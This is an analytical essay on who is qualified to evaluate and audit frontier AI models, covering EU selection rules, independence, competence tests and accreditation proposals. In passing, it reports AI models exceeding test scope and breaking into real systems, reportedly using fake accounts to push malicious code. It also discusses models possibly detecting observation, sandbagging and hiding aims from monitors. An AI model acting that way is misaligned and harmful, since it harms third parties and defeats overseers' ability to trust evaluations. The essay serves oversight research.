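No public authority approves external evaluators in advance, whereas national authorities do approve notified bodies. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, has to judge whether a developer chose a qualified, independent evaluator. It has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 and is still working out its criteria.

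In June 2026 the office invited experts to a workshop on the subject. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) asked for experience of high-quality evaluations, a record of "thought leadership" in AI governance such as prominent white papers, or both. The office selected 20 organisations, and experts from 19 of them attended online on 15 July. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* came out on 21 October with a written report on the workshop. It describes the aim as a system for scoring evaluators on qualification and independence. Participants broadly welcomed the proposal but raised some concerns, asked for clarifications and suggested criteria for scoring financial and management independence.

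Those suggestions address a gap in the code. It requires an independent evaluator to have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, but it doesn't say how much income from one developer counts as dependence. Presumably 2% of an evaluator's income does not and 90% does. If the office uses a scoring system, it also has to decide whether strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. If it added two marks out of ten, a team that scored nine for qualification and three for independence would tie with a team that scored six for both. A minimum mark for each would avoid this.

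The office chose its advisers by track record, as developers do when they choose evaluators. Some of the advising organisations probably also test models for developers, and so helped to shape criteria that will apply to them. Few other people know enough to advise, but established evaluators have an interest in criteria that favour long experience.

The AI Office described the October report as its current view, which may change. It has since begun looking at embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work temporarily inside the company. In its *Call for participants* on that subject, the European Commission again asks for experts.

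An earlier exercise came closer to testing evaluators. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations*, reported that an EU network of evaluators had reviewed outside evaluations of leading companies' models at a workshop that spring. The workshop was meant to inform later rules, but such reviews could also show the quality of an evaluator's work more directly than a list of publications does.

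### Experts who test models for the Commission

The European Commission can also test a model itself or appoint experts to do it. The July workshop did not cover these experts. They are subject to *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which has been in force since 10 August 2026.

The regulation gives the Commission three ways to find evaluators. It can publish a call for applicants, and may keep a standing list of suitable people whom it can later appoint without a further procedure. It can appoint members of its scientific panel directly. Or it can buy the service under the EU's ordinary procurement rules.

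The AI Act requires expertise in AI, independence from AI companies, and the ability to work diligently, accurately and objectively. It doesn't specify a degree, a number of years of experience or an examination, so the selection criteria in each call have to define the requirements more precisely. The Commission can therefore ask for biologists in one call and network security specialists in the next, but the standard can also change from call to call.

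Independence gets much closer attention. The Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI company, whether the expert has had a contract with one at any time in at least the previous 12 months, and whether the Commission has appointed the expert to evaluate models before. Experts declare their interests and must remain independent throughout. The company whose model they are testing may object to an expert and give its reasons, but the Commission may dismiss the expert on those grounds only if the company's evidence is unequivocal. This is a sensible safeguard, since a company could otherwise use objections to remove its toughest critics.

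These experts may see much more than an external evaluator usually does. The Commission can demand source code, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and every level of access the company gives its own employees. It can also make the company switch off any logging that would reveal what the experts are doing.

### The scientific panel

The scientific panel, which can supply some of these experts, advises the AI Office and national authorities. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how the European Commission must choose the panel's members. They need up-to-date scientific, technical or "sociotechnical" expertise, which can include knowledge of fundamental rights or of a sector that uses AI. They must also be independent, impartial and able to work accurately.

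The rest of the selection rules concern balance:

- The panel may have no more than 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms.
- Each EU country, along with Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, should have between one and three members if suitable people apply and the panel still covers the necessary expertise.
- At least four-fifths of the members must come from those countries.
- If two candidates are equally qualified, the Commission must prefer the one from the under-represented gender.

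The European Commission (2025) called for applicants and required them to have no job or contract with an AI company when they applied or at any time during their term. The Commission announced the appointments on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

The European Commission has published the names of all 60 members. They include Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists, and Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Most members work in universities. Their fields include capability evaluation, cyber attacks and the measurement of computing power.

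All 27 EU countries, Iceland and Norway have at least one member each, so the nationality rules reserved 29 places, nearly half the panel. Seven countries have reached the limit of three members. Nationals of the EU, Iceland and Norway hold 49 places, one more than the minimum, and the other 11 members come from eight countries, including the United States, Britain and China.

These rules could keep out a fourth German applicant who is better than anyone from a smaller country. But they apply to nationality, so an Austrian who has spent ten years at a London evaluator still counts as Austrian. The panel also advises authorities across Europe, which will probably trust it more if its members come from more than three or four countries. And the panel's 60 members don't all need to be among the 60 best evaluators, because the Commission assigns each task to the members with the right expertise.

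Outsiders can check panel members more easily than they can check most evaluators, because the Commission must publish members' CVs and declarations of interest. Members must declare anything others could reasonably see as compromising, which presumably includes an employer's work for AI companies.

The panel can also formally alert the AI Office to a systemic risk, which most evaluators are never asked to do. An alert needs the votes of at least a simple majority of members, or 31 if all 60 places are filled. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which people had lost control of models. Members first met in person at its second regular meeting, on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

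### What developers look for

Outside these European procedures, developers choose their own evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how companies in the forum, an industry body for frontier developers, approach this. They look for different skills depending on the job:

| Type of assessment | What the assessor does | Skills that developers look for |
|---|---|---|
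| Replication | Repeats the developer's tests | AI, statistics and knowledge of the risk |
| Methodology review | Checks whether the tests measure what they are meant to | The science of evaluation and knowledge of the risk |
| Holistic review | Checks the reasoning from the results to the conclusion that the model is safe | Structured safety arguments, systems thinking and knowledge of the risk |
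| Open-ended assessment | Tests the model with the assessor's own methods | Elicitation, evaluation methods, and knowledge of the risk and how people might exploit it |
| Adversarial testing | Tries to get round the model's safeguards | Attack techniques and knowledge of the risk |

This list is more useful than the EU's in one respect, because it starts from the job the assessor has to do. A cyber security specialist might be excellent at adversarial testing but not know how to review a safety argument. Unlike Britain's competence criteria for functional safety, the forum's list has no levels of competence or method of checking it. It also sets no minimum experience. The forum describes what its members do or have considered, and acknowledges that standards for qualifying and accrediting assessors are at an early stage.

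The forum also reports that people with both elicitation skills and deep knowledge of a risk are scarce. A biologist with 15 years of laboratory experience, for example, has usually not spent that time learning how to get the best performance from a language model.

### Independence and the AEF-1 standard

Evaluators have begun to write their own rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organisations, has a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations.

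AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a September open letter with more than 100 signatories, applies similar ideas to evaluators who work inside companies. It calls on developers to embed several organisations, each with "deep relevant technical expertise", and to let them disclose where they disagree with one another or with the company. It also says evaluators should not belong to a frontier developer, do other significant business with one, or accept payment that depends on what they find. The letter is much more specific about these conflicts of interest than about the expertise evaluators need, perhaps because ownership and payments are easier to check.

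The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that AEF-1's rules on conflicts of interest leave large loopholes. He says its check on employment misses people who recently left the developer, used to consult for it or are considering a job offer from it. AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but does not expressly forbid control by one. The Commission's rule for its own experts would probably catch some of these cases, because it covers contracts from at least the previous 12 months.

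Bak-Coleman's earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), traced links between the forum's members, AI companies and a small group of charitable funders. One example is Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight and used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

Links like these do not show that anyone's findings were wrong, and they are hard to avoid. People who know how frontier models work often learned it at a company that builds them, so a strict ban on former employees would exclude some of the most competent evaluators. IEC 61508 involves the same trade-off between independence and competence. A waiting period would be a reasonable compromise, though knowledge of frontier models goes out of date quickly.

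Bak-Coleman's point about future access is harder to answer, because an evaluator that wants the developer to invite it back has a reason to be lenient, even if it has no financial or personal ties to the developer. This applies wherever the developer chooses the evaluator, including under the EU's code.

### Government institutes and American law

The British and American government institutes that test frontier models have filled senior posts with people known for their work at AI companies and in research. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the US institute in 2024. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, became research director at the British one. Outsiders can check reputations like these, but for more junior staff they have to trust the institute's hiring. An employer can give candidates technical tests, but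 these help outsiders only if they know what the tests covered.

The institutes belong to a wider network of ten members, including the EU, Japan and Kenya, that is trying to make evaluation more consistent. In July 2026 the network issued guidance for third-party evaluators, mainly on how to run automated tests (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026). An evaluator could follow it closely and produce sound results without forming a view on whether the model should be released.

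American law has so far left the choice of evaluator to the developer. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to disclose how far third-party evaluators took part in assessing a new model. As enacted, the act sets no qualifications for these evaluators. A developer can comply by naming an evaluator that nobody else would consider competent, although the disclosure lets critics object.

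CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that California was among the governments seeking mandatory AI audits, and that legislators were still learning about the pitfalls. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes American proposals that include state and federal bills and industry schemes. It cautions that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want them to, and that people disagree about which risks matter most. A law requiring audits would create demand for qualified assessors long before people agreed on what those assessors should know.

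### Running tests and judging the risk

The European code, the panel's selection rules and the Frontier Model Forum's account all rely on expertise that candidates have already shown through degrees, publications or past work, and none requires an examination. Apart from the panel and the forum's holistic reviewers, the people selected mostly run or check tests, which is only part of deciding whether a model is safe enough.

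Suppose the developer has decided that its model is acceptable if it answers fewer than 50% of the questions correctly on a test of laboratory skills. An outside team tests the model and gets 42%. The team's qualifications are good evidence that 42% is about right and that better instructions or tools would not have pushed the score much higher. But the decision to release the model depends on other questions too:

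- Why is 50% the limit, and not 30%?
- Does a score on written questions show how much the model would help someone in a real laboratory?
- How many people might try, and would the safeguards stop them?
- How much of the remaining danger should the public have to accept?

Under the European code, the developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and makes the final decision by applying them. External evaluators supply test results for that decision. The line in the imagined safety case, "An independent assessor judged the remaining risk acceptable", therefore describes a judgment that the code does not require any external evaluator to make. An official who read it might reasonably assume that the assessor was chosen for the ability to make that judgment, when the developer had only looked for someone able to test the model.

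Martino Lena (2026) makes a related criticism in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. Developers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, but nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. This would help someone assessing the whole argument to ask why the developer stopped testing when it did.

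Testing and judging overlap. People who design a test have to decide which dangers it should cover, and they often know its weaknesses better than anyone. Under the code, evaluation teams should also have a "holistic and multi-disciplinary understanding" of the risk. But an excellent tester can be a poor judge of how criminals behave or how reliable a company's safeguards will be in two years.

The Frontier Model Forum treats judging the whole safety argument as a separate job. Its holistic reviewers look for mistakes such as taking a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, ignoring unfavourable results, and assuming that attackers will not find simple ways round the safeguards. Finding these mistakes takes experience with safety arguments, which the EU's indicative qualifications do not mention. A reviewer who only reads documents may also miss what a tester would discover, so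 the job probably needs both reviewers and testers. Some organisations have attempted this kind of review, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report in October 2026, but no published rule sets out who is qualified to do it.

### Should the rules be stricter?

There is a good case for keeping the rules flexible. The field is so new that requiring ten years' experience would exclude everyone, and requiring a doctorate would exclude some of the engineers who invented the tests. An examination would be slow to change and would need agreed answers, but few exist for questions such as how well a test of laboratory knowledge predicts the danger of an attack. The EU sets loose criteria for people and stricter ones for their tests, so a team can use a method invented last month if it can show that the method works.

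Flexible rules also suit a small field in which experts choose the evaluators. A frontier developer's staff can usually tell whether a visiting evaluator understands elicitation, much as an experienced engineer can tell whether a colleague understands shutdown systems.

However, the official who reads the safety case, not the developer's staff, is the one relying on the evaluation. That official cannot tell whether an evaluator's "equivalent experience" is really equivalent, and the company that decided it was has an interest in the result. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public.

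Developers help to create evaluators' track records, because someone can gain experience testing an unreleased frontier model only if its developer grants access. An evaluator that developers like will get more invitations, publish more evaluations and look better qualified each year, while a harsher one may never build up a record. A long list of evaluations also doesn't show that their conclusions were right, since that may not be known yet.

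The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that developers' safety claims rest on their own tests or on tests by evaluators they select. It therefore proposes a body that would accredit evaluators and fund their work. Its description fits most of the commercial market fairly well, but leaves out the government institutes that also test models.

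Funding would be easier to reform than accreditation. To accredit evaluators, the clearinghouse would need a standard of competence, which the British government found lacking when it tried to plan accreditation for AI assurance firms. The clearinghouse could pay evaluators and assign them to developers without one, using criteria as loose as the EU's to decide who may join the pool. The Gujarat experiment suggests that this could improve honesty even if it didn't make evaluators more competent, though the pollution regulator there could also order repeat readings.

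For each external evaluation, developers could immediately start publishing which team members met which of the EU's indicative qualifications, and whether anyone had experience judging a whole safety argument. Britain's ISA Working Group already expects safety assessors to justify their competence in writing. Disclosure would not exclude any good evaluator, and an official reading the evaluation would at least know what "qualified" meant in that case.

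## What must a frontier risk assessor be able to do, and how could that be tested?

Before setting rules for who may judge a frontier developer's whole safety argument, a certifier would have to analyse what the job involves. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has judged such arguments several times.

### A job analysis of one review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that catastrophic risk from its models' misalignment was low. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developer did not intend. The argument has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (claim 1) and that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways a catastrophe could happen (claim 7).

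In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing and METR kept all its conclusions.

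The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

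A thorough review of this argument calls for at least seven kinds of knowledge:

| Knowledge | What the reviewer has to judge | Error an unqualified assessor might make |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Could the models have dangerous abilities that the tests did not bring out? | Takes a low score as the most the model can do |
| Experimental design | Do lessons from deliberately adversarial training runs apply to ordinary ones? | Counts ten similar experiments as ten independent pieces of evidence |
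| Misaligned behaviour | Does good conduct in tests predict good conduct at work? | Forgets that a model may recognise a test |
| Security | Would monitoring and sealed test environments stop a model that tried to cause harm? | Counts the safeguards without asking what could defeat all of them |
| Domain science | Which routes to catastrophe are realistic, and has Anthropic left any out? | Looks for dramatic attacks and overlooks quieter ones |
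| Critique of arguments | Do the eight claims together support "low"? | Accepts the argument because the conclusion seems right |
| Inspection of organisations | Do staff follow the procedures in the report? | Takes a written procedure as proof that people follow it |

Anthropic has made its own mistakes in experimental design. Its February 2026 report used a staff survey to help argue that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence, including its own evaluations. An assessor who checked only whether the conclusion was right would have approved the report and missed the survey's flaws.

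Even specialists find misaligned behaviour hard to interpret. The UK's AI Security Institute ran a hacking test on Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's models, 43 times. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine runs the model acted outside the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about why newer models had behaved better. The newer models might have been trained better, or they might have detected that they were being watched. An assessor who considered only the first explanation would find the results reassuring.

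A security specialist would also ask how a company chose the records it searched. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts (records of a model's work) for cases in which Claude had reached the internet during hacking tests. The search found three incidents in which Claude broke into real systems. The search missed a fourth because it left out a set of transcripts, and Anthropic noticed the gap only while gathering material for METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious.

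An assessor would need to know biology to judge a claim about biological weapons, and mostly AI research to judge the misalignment argument. One danger Anthropic considers is "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model does slightly worse work than it could across many tasks. A model that weakened a company's safety research this way might never set off an alarm designed to catch break-ins.

Critiquing an argument partly means noticing when its claims depend on one another. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is severely misaligned without anyone knowing, and that the safeguards fail 10% of the time. Multiplying these figures gives a 1% chance of harm. But a model that can hide its aims from testers can probably also hide its actions from monitors. If the safeguards fail half the time against such a model, the chance of harm is 5%. Anthropic makes some allowance for this by considering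 harm from known misalignment "likely" to be mitigated, but harm from undetected, pervasive misalignment only "somewhat likely" to be. The reviewer has to decide whether that allowance is large enough.

Jurkovic and colleagues had only Anthropic's report and could not inspect the company, so however skilled they were, they could not have learned whether its staff read the alerts. For an earlier review, of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) could at least draw on its own measurements of the model and early results from unreleased tests.

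### Why the field question falls on the team

The claim that misalignment risk is low belongs to seven fields, so for almost any individual the answer to Walton's field question is "partly".

A rough calculation shows how rare the exceptions would be. Suppose a third of experienced evaluators are competent in each area, and that skill in one area says nothing about skill in another. The share who are competent in all seven is:

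> (1/3)⁷ ≈ 1 in 2,200

Real skills overlap, so the true share is probably higher. Someone good at elicitation, for example, has usually learned a lot about experimental design. But a biologist has little reason to learn network security, and neither field teaches people to interview staff who may be covering for a manager.

A team does much better, but under the same assumptions, six evaluators picked at random would cover all seven areas only about 53% of the time. Whoever assembles the team has to choose members who fill each other's gaps. The official who relies on the review should therefore ask which member made each judgment and whether anyone on the team was competent to make it, since a list of the members' degrees doesn't show this.

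Teams can also make mistakes that no member would make alone. The elicitation specialist may not worry much about a dangerous ability because the monitors would catch any misuse, while the security specialist may accept weak monitors because the tests found no dangerous ability. Each relies on the other's reassurance, so somebody on the team needs to read the whole argument and check for circular reasoning.

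### How fast do these skills date?

METR measures progress in AI partly by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. The tasks are largely in software. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated in November that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A certificate that lasts three years would therefore span ten doublings:

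> 36 months ÷ 3.6 months = 10 doublings, and 2¹⁰ = 1,024

Public models already manage tasks of up to 27 hours. Nobody knows whether the trend will continue, but if it did for another three years, they would manage tasks of about 27,600 hours, or roughly 14 years of full-time work.

The past trend seems fairly secure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every case. A 10% error in either direction would change the thousandfold increase to roughly 550-fold or 2,200-fold. The horizons are less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could make them wrong by a factor of about two.

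The models' horizon measures what they can do, not how much assessors need to know or how quickly their knowledge goes out of date. Even a thousandfold increase affects an assessor's job only when a new ability makes an old method or argument fail. Counting a missing survey answer as a "no" will be just as wrong in 2029 as in February 2026, and organisations will probably still describe procedures that their staff don't follow. But knowledge of which instructions bring out a model's best performance may be out of date within months.

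The indirect effect can still be large. Jurkovic and colleagues accepted that the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough, and that reason gets weaker with every doubling. Once it no longer holds, a developer has to argue that its model would not cause a catastrophe, or that the developer would stop it. Checking that a model *cannot* do something mainly requires skill in elicitation, but checking that it *would not*, or that it would be stopped, requires an understanding of misaligned behaviour and security. Assessors who were well qualified to judge the argument from capability may therefore be poorly qualified to judge its replacements, even if they have kept all their skills.

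Assessors also have to judge work done by AI. In its wider search, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts. A person spending one minute on each would need about 77 working years, so the assessor must decide how far to trust Claude's search, for example by planting known incidents and counting how many it finds.

AI does not yet do all of an assessor's work. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, a task somewhat like reviewing a safety case. These results are from November 2026 and may not hold for long.

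### Testing assessors on their work

A certifier could give candidates a mock risk report with planted flaws. Some flaws could come from real reports, such as a missing answer that the company counted as a "no" or a search that left out some of the records. Others could be omissions, such as a route to catastrophe that the report never mentions. The mock report should also contain sound passages that look suspicious, so that examiners can count false alarms.

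The examiners need to agree on what counts as a flaw, which will be easy for wrong arithmetic and hard for an overconfident reading of an ambiguous experiment. A test limited to undisputed flaws would therefore leave out much of the job. Examiners should also run the mock report through an AI model first. Anthropic had Claude review its own risk assessment, so candidates will presumably use such tools at work. If a model alone finds 14 of 20 flaws, a candidate who finds 12 adds something only if they include some that the model missed.

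Candidates may look harder for flaws in an examination than they would at work. A certifier can avoid this problem by having **a second team repeat a real audit** without seeing the first team's findings. The overlap between the two lists even gives an estimate of what both teams missed. Suppose the first team finds 12 flaws, the second finds ten, and six are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws. If it also found half of all the flaws, the total is 20:

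> 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

Together the teams found 16 flaws, which leaves about four that neither found. This estimate is too low if some flaws are hard for everyone to find, because both teams will find the same easy ones. The method also requires the developer to give access twice, and a second audit may cost as much as the first.

**Agreement between assessors** is cheaper to measure, but the raw figure can flatter them. Suppose two people rate the same 100 claims, each calls 90 of them adequate, and they give the same rating to 86. If they had handed out their ratings at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed on about 82. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, is:

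> (86 − 82) ÷ (100 − 82) ≈ 0.22

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, so these two assessors barely share a standard. One of them may be incompetent, or "adequate" may be too vague a word. Even high agreement would not prove competence, because two people who took the same course may make the same mistakes.

Certifiers could also **score forecasts**. An assessor might give the probability that another team will push a model's score on a test above 50% within three months. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. If the model passes 50%, an assessor who said 80% gets 0.04 and one who said 50% gets 0.25. If it doesn't, they get 0.64 and 0.25. Luck strongly affects the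 score on a single forecast, so the certifier would need dozens from each person.

Forecasts like these give assessors the quick, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein considered necessary for reliable intuition. They can show which assessors are habitually overconfident about what models will do next, but not which are good at estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

Outsiders can also judge an assessor's past work if they can see the evidence behind it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that other scientists can tell which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the developer. Cotra helped produce METR's report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR published an account of its methods for that report, but not its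 prompts or code. This kind of checking requires almost nothing from a certifier, but it depends on how much the developer allows the evaluator to publish.

### A trial with 20 planted flaws

A relying party could not use these tests to judge whether a certificate is worth asking for unless people without the certificate took them too. Suppose certificate holders find 12 of 20 planted flaws, comparable assessors without the certificate find 11, and both groups raise the same number of false alarms. The equal number of false alarms means that the holders did not find the extra flaw simply by objecting to more of the report.

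If each figure comes from a single person, the trial provides almost no evidence about the certificate. The difference is five percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −26 to +36. A certificate holder might find five fewer flaws than someone without one, or seven more. The result doesn't justify concluding that the certificate helps or that it makes no difference.

A larger trial could settle the matter. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false positive, and the factor 7.85 in the standard formula stands for those two choices. The number of attempts to find a flaw that each group needs is:

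> 7.85 × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,530

At 20 flaws each, that is 77 people in each group. But this assumes that a person's answers are independent, and good assessors find many flaws while poor ones find few. Twenty answers from one person therefore contain less information than 20 answers from 20 people. If the correlation between one person's answers is 0.1, the sample must be 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as large, or about 222 people in each group.

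There may not be 444 people in the world who do this job. A longer mock report, with 100 flaws instead of 20, wouldn't help much because the trial would still need about 167 people in each group. A trial with 20 people in each group is more realistic, but it could reliably detect a difference only if it were at least three or four flaws. That may be good enough, because a certificate whose holders find 15 flaws when others find 11 would be well worth asking for, and a small trial would probably detect that difference.

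Even a proven difference of one flaw might not matter much in practice. If two assessors without the certificate work separately and miss flaws independently, they will find about 80% of them between them:

> 1 − 0.45² ≈ 0.80

That is 16 of the 20, compared with 12 for a single certificate holder. Real assessors tend to miss the same difficult flaws, so the gain would be smaller. But a buyer with a limited budget might still do better to hire a second assessor than to insist on the certificate.

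The trial also doesn't show why the holders did better. The course may have taught them something, or better assessors may have been more likely to take it. An official who only wants to choose between assessors can ignore this question, but a government that plans to send everyone on the course would have to answer it by assigning people to the course at random and testing them afterwards.

### The proposal for accredited frontier auditors

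The most developed plan for deciding who may audit frontier developers is in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026). It proposes that outside auditors verify developers' claims about safety and security, using deep access to confidential information. Auditors would examine the whole company, not only its models, because harm can also come from a stolen model or one used only internally.

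The plan separates how good an audit is from how much it covers. It defines four AI Assurance Levels. Level 1 is the best of current practice and the plan's recommended starting point for all frontier AI. Level 2, the near-term goal for the leading companies, gives auditors more access and relies less on what the company says. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At Level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Jurkovic and colleagues' review relied entirely on Anthropic's own account, so it would rank low on this scale however able the reviewers were.

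An accreditation programme would approve auditors and grant them tiered certifications and specialty endorsements. A team endorsed in security but not in biology, for instance, would need a partner to audit a claim about biological weapons. This resembles the modular tracks that Groves and colleagues recommend for AI auditors generally, and it suits a job that spans seven fields. The endorsements would also let an official check whether a team has expertise in the relevant field without understanding the field.

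A non-profit "auditor of auditors" would oversee the auditors, modelled on the PCAOB, which inspects American company audits. It could discipline auditors, for example by revoking their accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. Brundage and colleagues also want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund independent studies of how good audits and auditors are, and to publish the results. Such studies could usefully include planted flaws and repeated audits. Without these tests, the programme would have to award its tiers based on degrees and past work, the criteria the EU's code uses.

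The proposal would also make audit findings expire when their main assumptions no longer hold, such as when a developer releases a new model. The same rule would make sense for endorsements in fast-changing fields such as elicitation.

### Objections to accreditation

**Too few people can do the work.** If only a few dozen people are good enough, strict accreditation could leave developers without auditors, while lenient accreditation would be weak evidence of competence. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the number of auditors has to grow quickly without a loss of quality. They suggest that organisations subcontract or form consortia to cover every necessary field, and that auditors automate their procedures where they can. Consortia make better use of scarce experts but don't create any, so a shortage in one field, such as biology, would still limit how many audits can be done.

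**Accreditation could shut out newcomers.** Established evaluators would probably help write the standards, and several of the people who wrote the proposal work for organisations that assess models, including METR and Apollo Research. Tiers could reduce the problem by letting a new firm start with simpler audits. The proposal also calls for legal protection for people who do safety research and audits in good faith, if they follow established best practice. That condition could favour established firms, since they largely decide what best practice is. Admission by blind performance tests would be fairer to newcomers, because a candidate's employer doesn't affect how hard a planted flaw is to find.

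Auditors may be captured by developers if they grow too close to them. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that this has already happened with METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest. He also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

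Brundage and colleagues propose mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and looking for ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. These remedies would deal with money and job offers better than with friendships. An overseer with the power to revoke accreditation would partly answer the complaint about authority, because the developer could no longer decide alone whose work counts.

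The overseer could also be captured. The PCAOB may already have become more lenient since the government replaced most of its board. An overseer whose standards need government approval has more legitimacy than a private association, but it is also more vulnerable to pressure from a government that wants fewer problems reported.

The remaining worry is that audits would turn into checklists, so the proposal standardises the process but leaves auditors free to choose their methods, set their own measures and widen the scope when they find something unexpected. This is probably right for such a new field, but it makes the overseer's job much harder. An inspector can easily confirm that an auditor completed a list of steps, but has to be about as competent as the auditor to judge whether they were the right steps. The overseer would therefore be competing with auditors and developers for the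 same scarce people.

Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful models might try to escape human control, and that what companies say about this is mostly too vague to verify or disprove. An accreditation programme that started now might therefore test candidates on methods that turn out to be wrong. This is a strong argument against a fixed syllabus but a weaker one against a test with planted flaws, because counting a missing answer as a "no" is a mistake under any theory of misalignment.

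### More access for evaluators

Developers have since given evaluators more access, but they still choose the evaluators. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a METR pilot that assessed the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. The pilot, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), came close to the company-wide view that Brundage and colleagues recommend.

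Developers also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and quotes Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, who says that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Anthropic agrees that evaluators need expertise, including an understanding of how evaluations go wrong, but Anthropic also decides which evaluators have that expertise.

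Deeper access has already led METR to a more pointed conclusion. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) covers another part of the August report and draws on extensive confidential data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Access also makes the public more dependent on the evaluator's competence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping Anthropic's competitors. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outside experts who read the report cannot check whether METR's staff chose the right one.
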